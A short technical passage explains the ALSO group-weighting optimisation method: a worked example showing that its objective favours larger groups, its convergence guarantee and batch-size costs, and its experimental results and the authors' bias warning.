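ALSO needs a further change before a developer can use it to help small groups. In its published objective, $L_a$ is proportional to a group's total loss, not its average loss. Suppose 90% of people belong to a group with an average loss of 0.2 and 10% to a group with an average loss of 0.6. Then $L_a$ is 0.36 for the larger group and 0.12 for the smaller one, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the larger, better-served group receives 92% of the weight. If $L_a$ used group averages, the smaller group would receive most of the weight.

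Feoktistov and colleagues prove that ALSO converges for neural networks with smooth losses, in the sense that the gradient of the minimax objective becomes small. FairDRO has no comparable guarantee. In the proof for ALSO, halving the permitted size of the gradient requires about four times as many steps and batches four times as large, so the result does not cover training to arbitrary precision with a small, fixed batch.

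In tests on 14 tabular datasets, with a separate weight for each case, ALSO had the best average result on 11, often by a small margin. Other experiments weighted groups, which were types of attack on an image classifier, computers sharing the training work, or classes of image. None of the experiments measured accuracy gaps between groups of people, and Feoktistov and colleagues warn that methods of this kind could amplify biases in the data.
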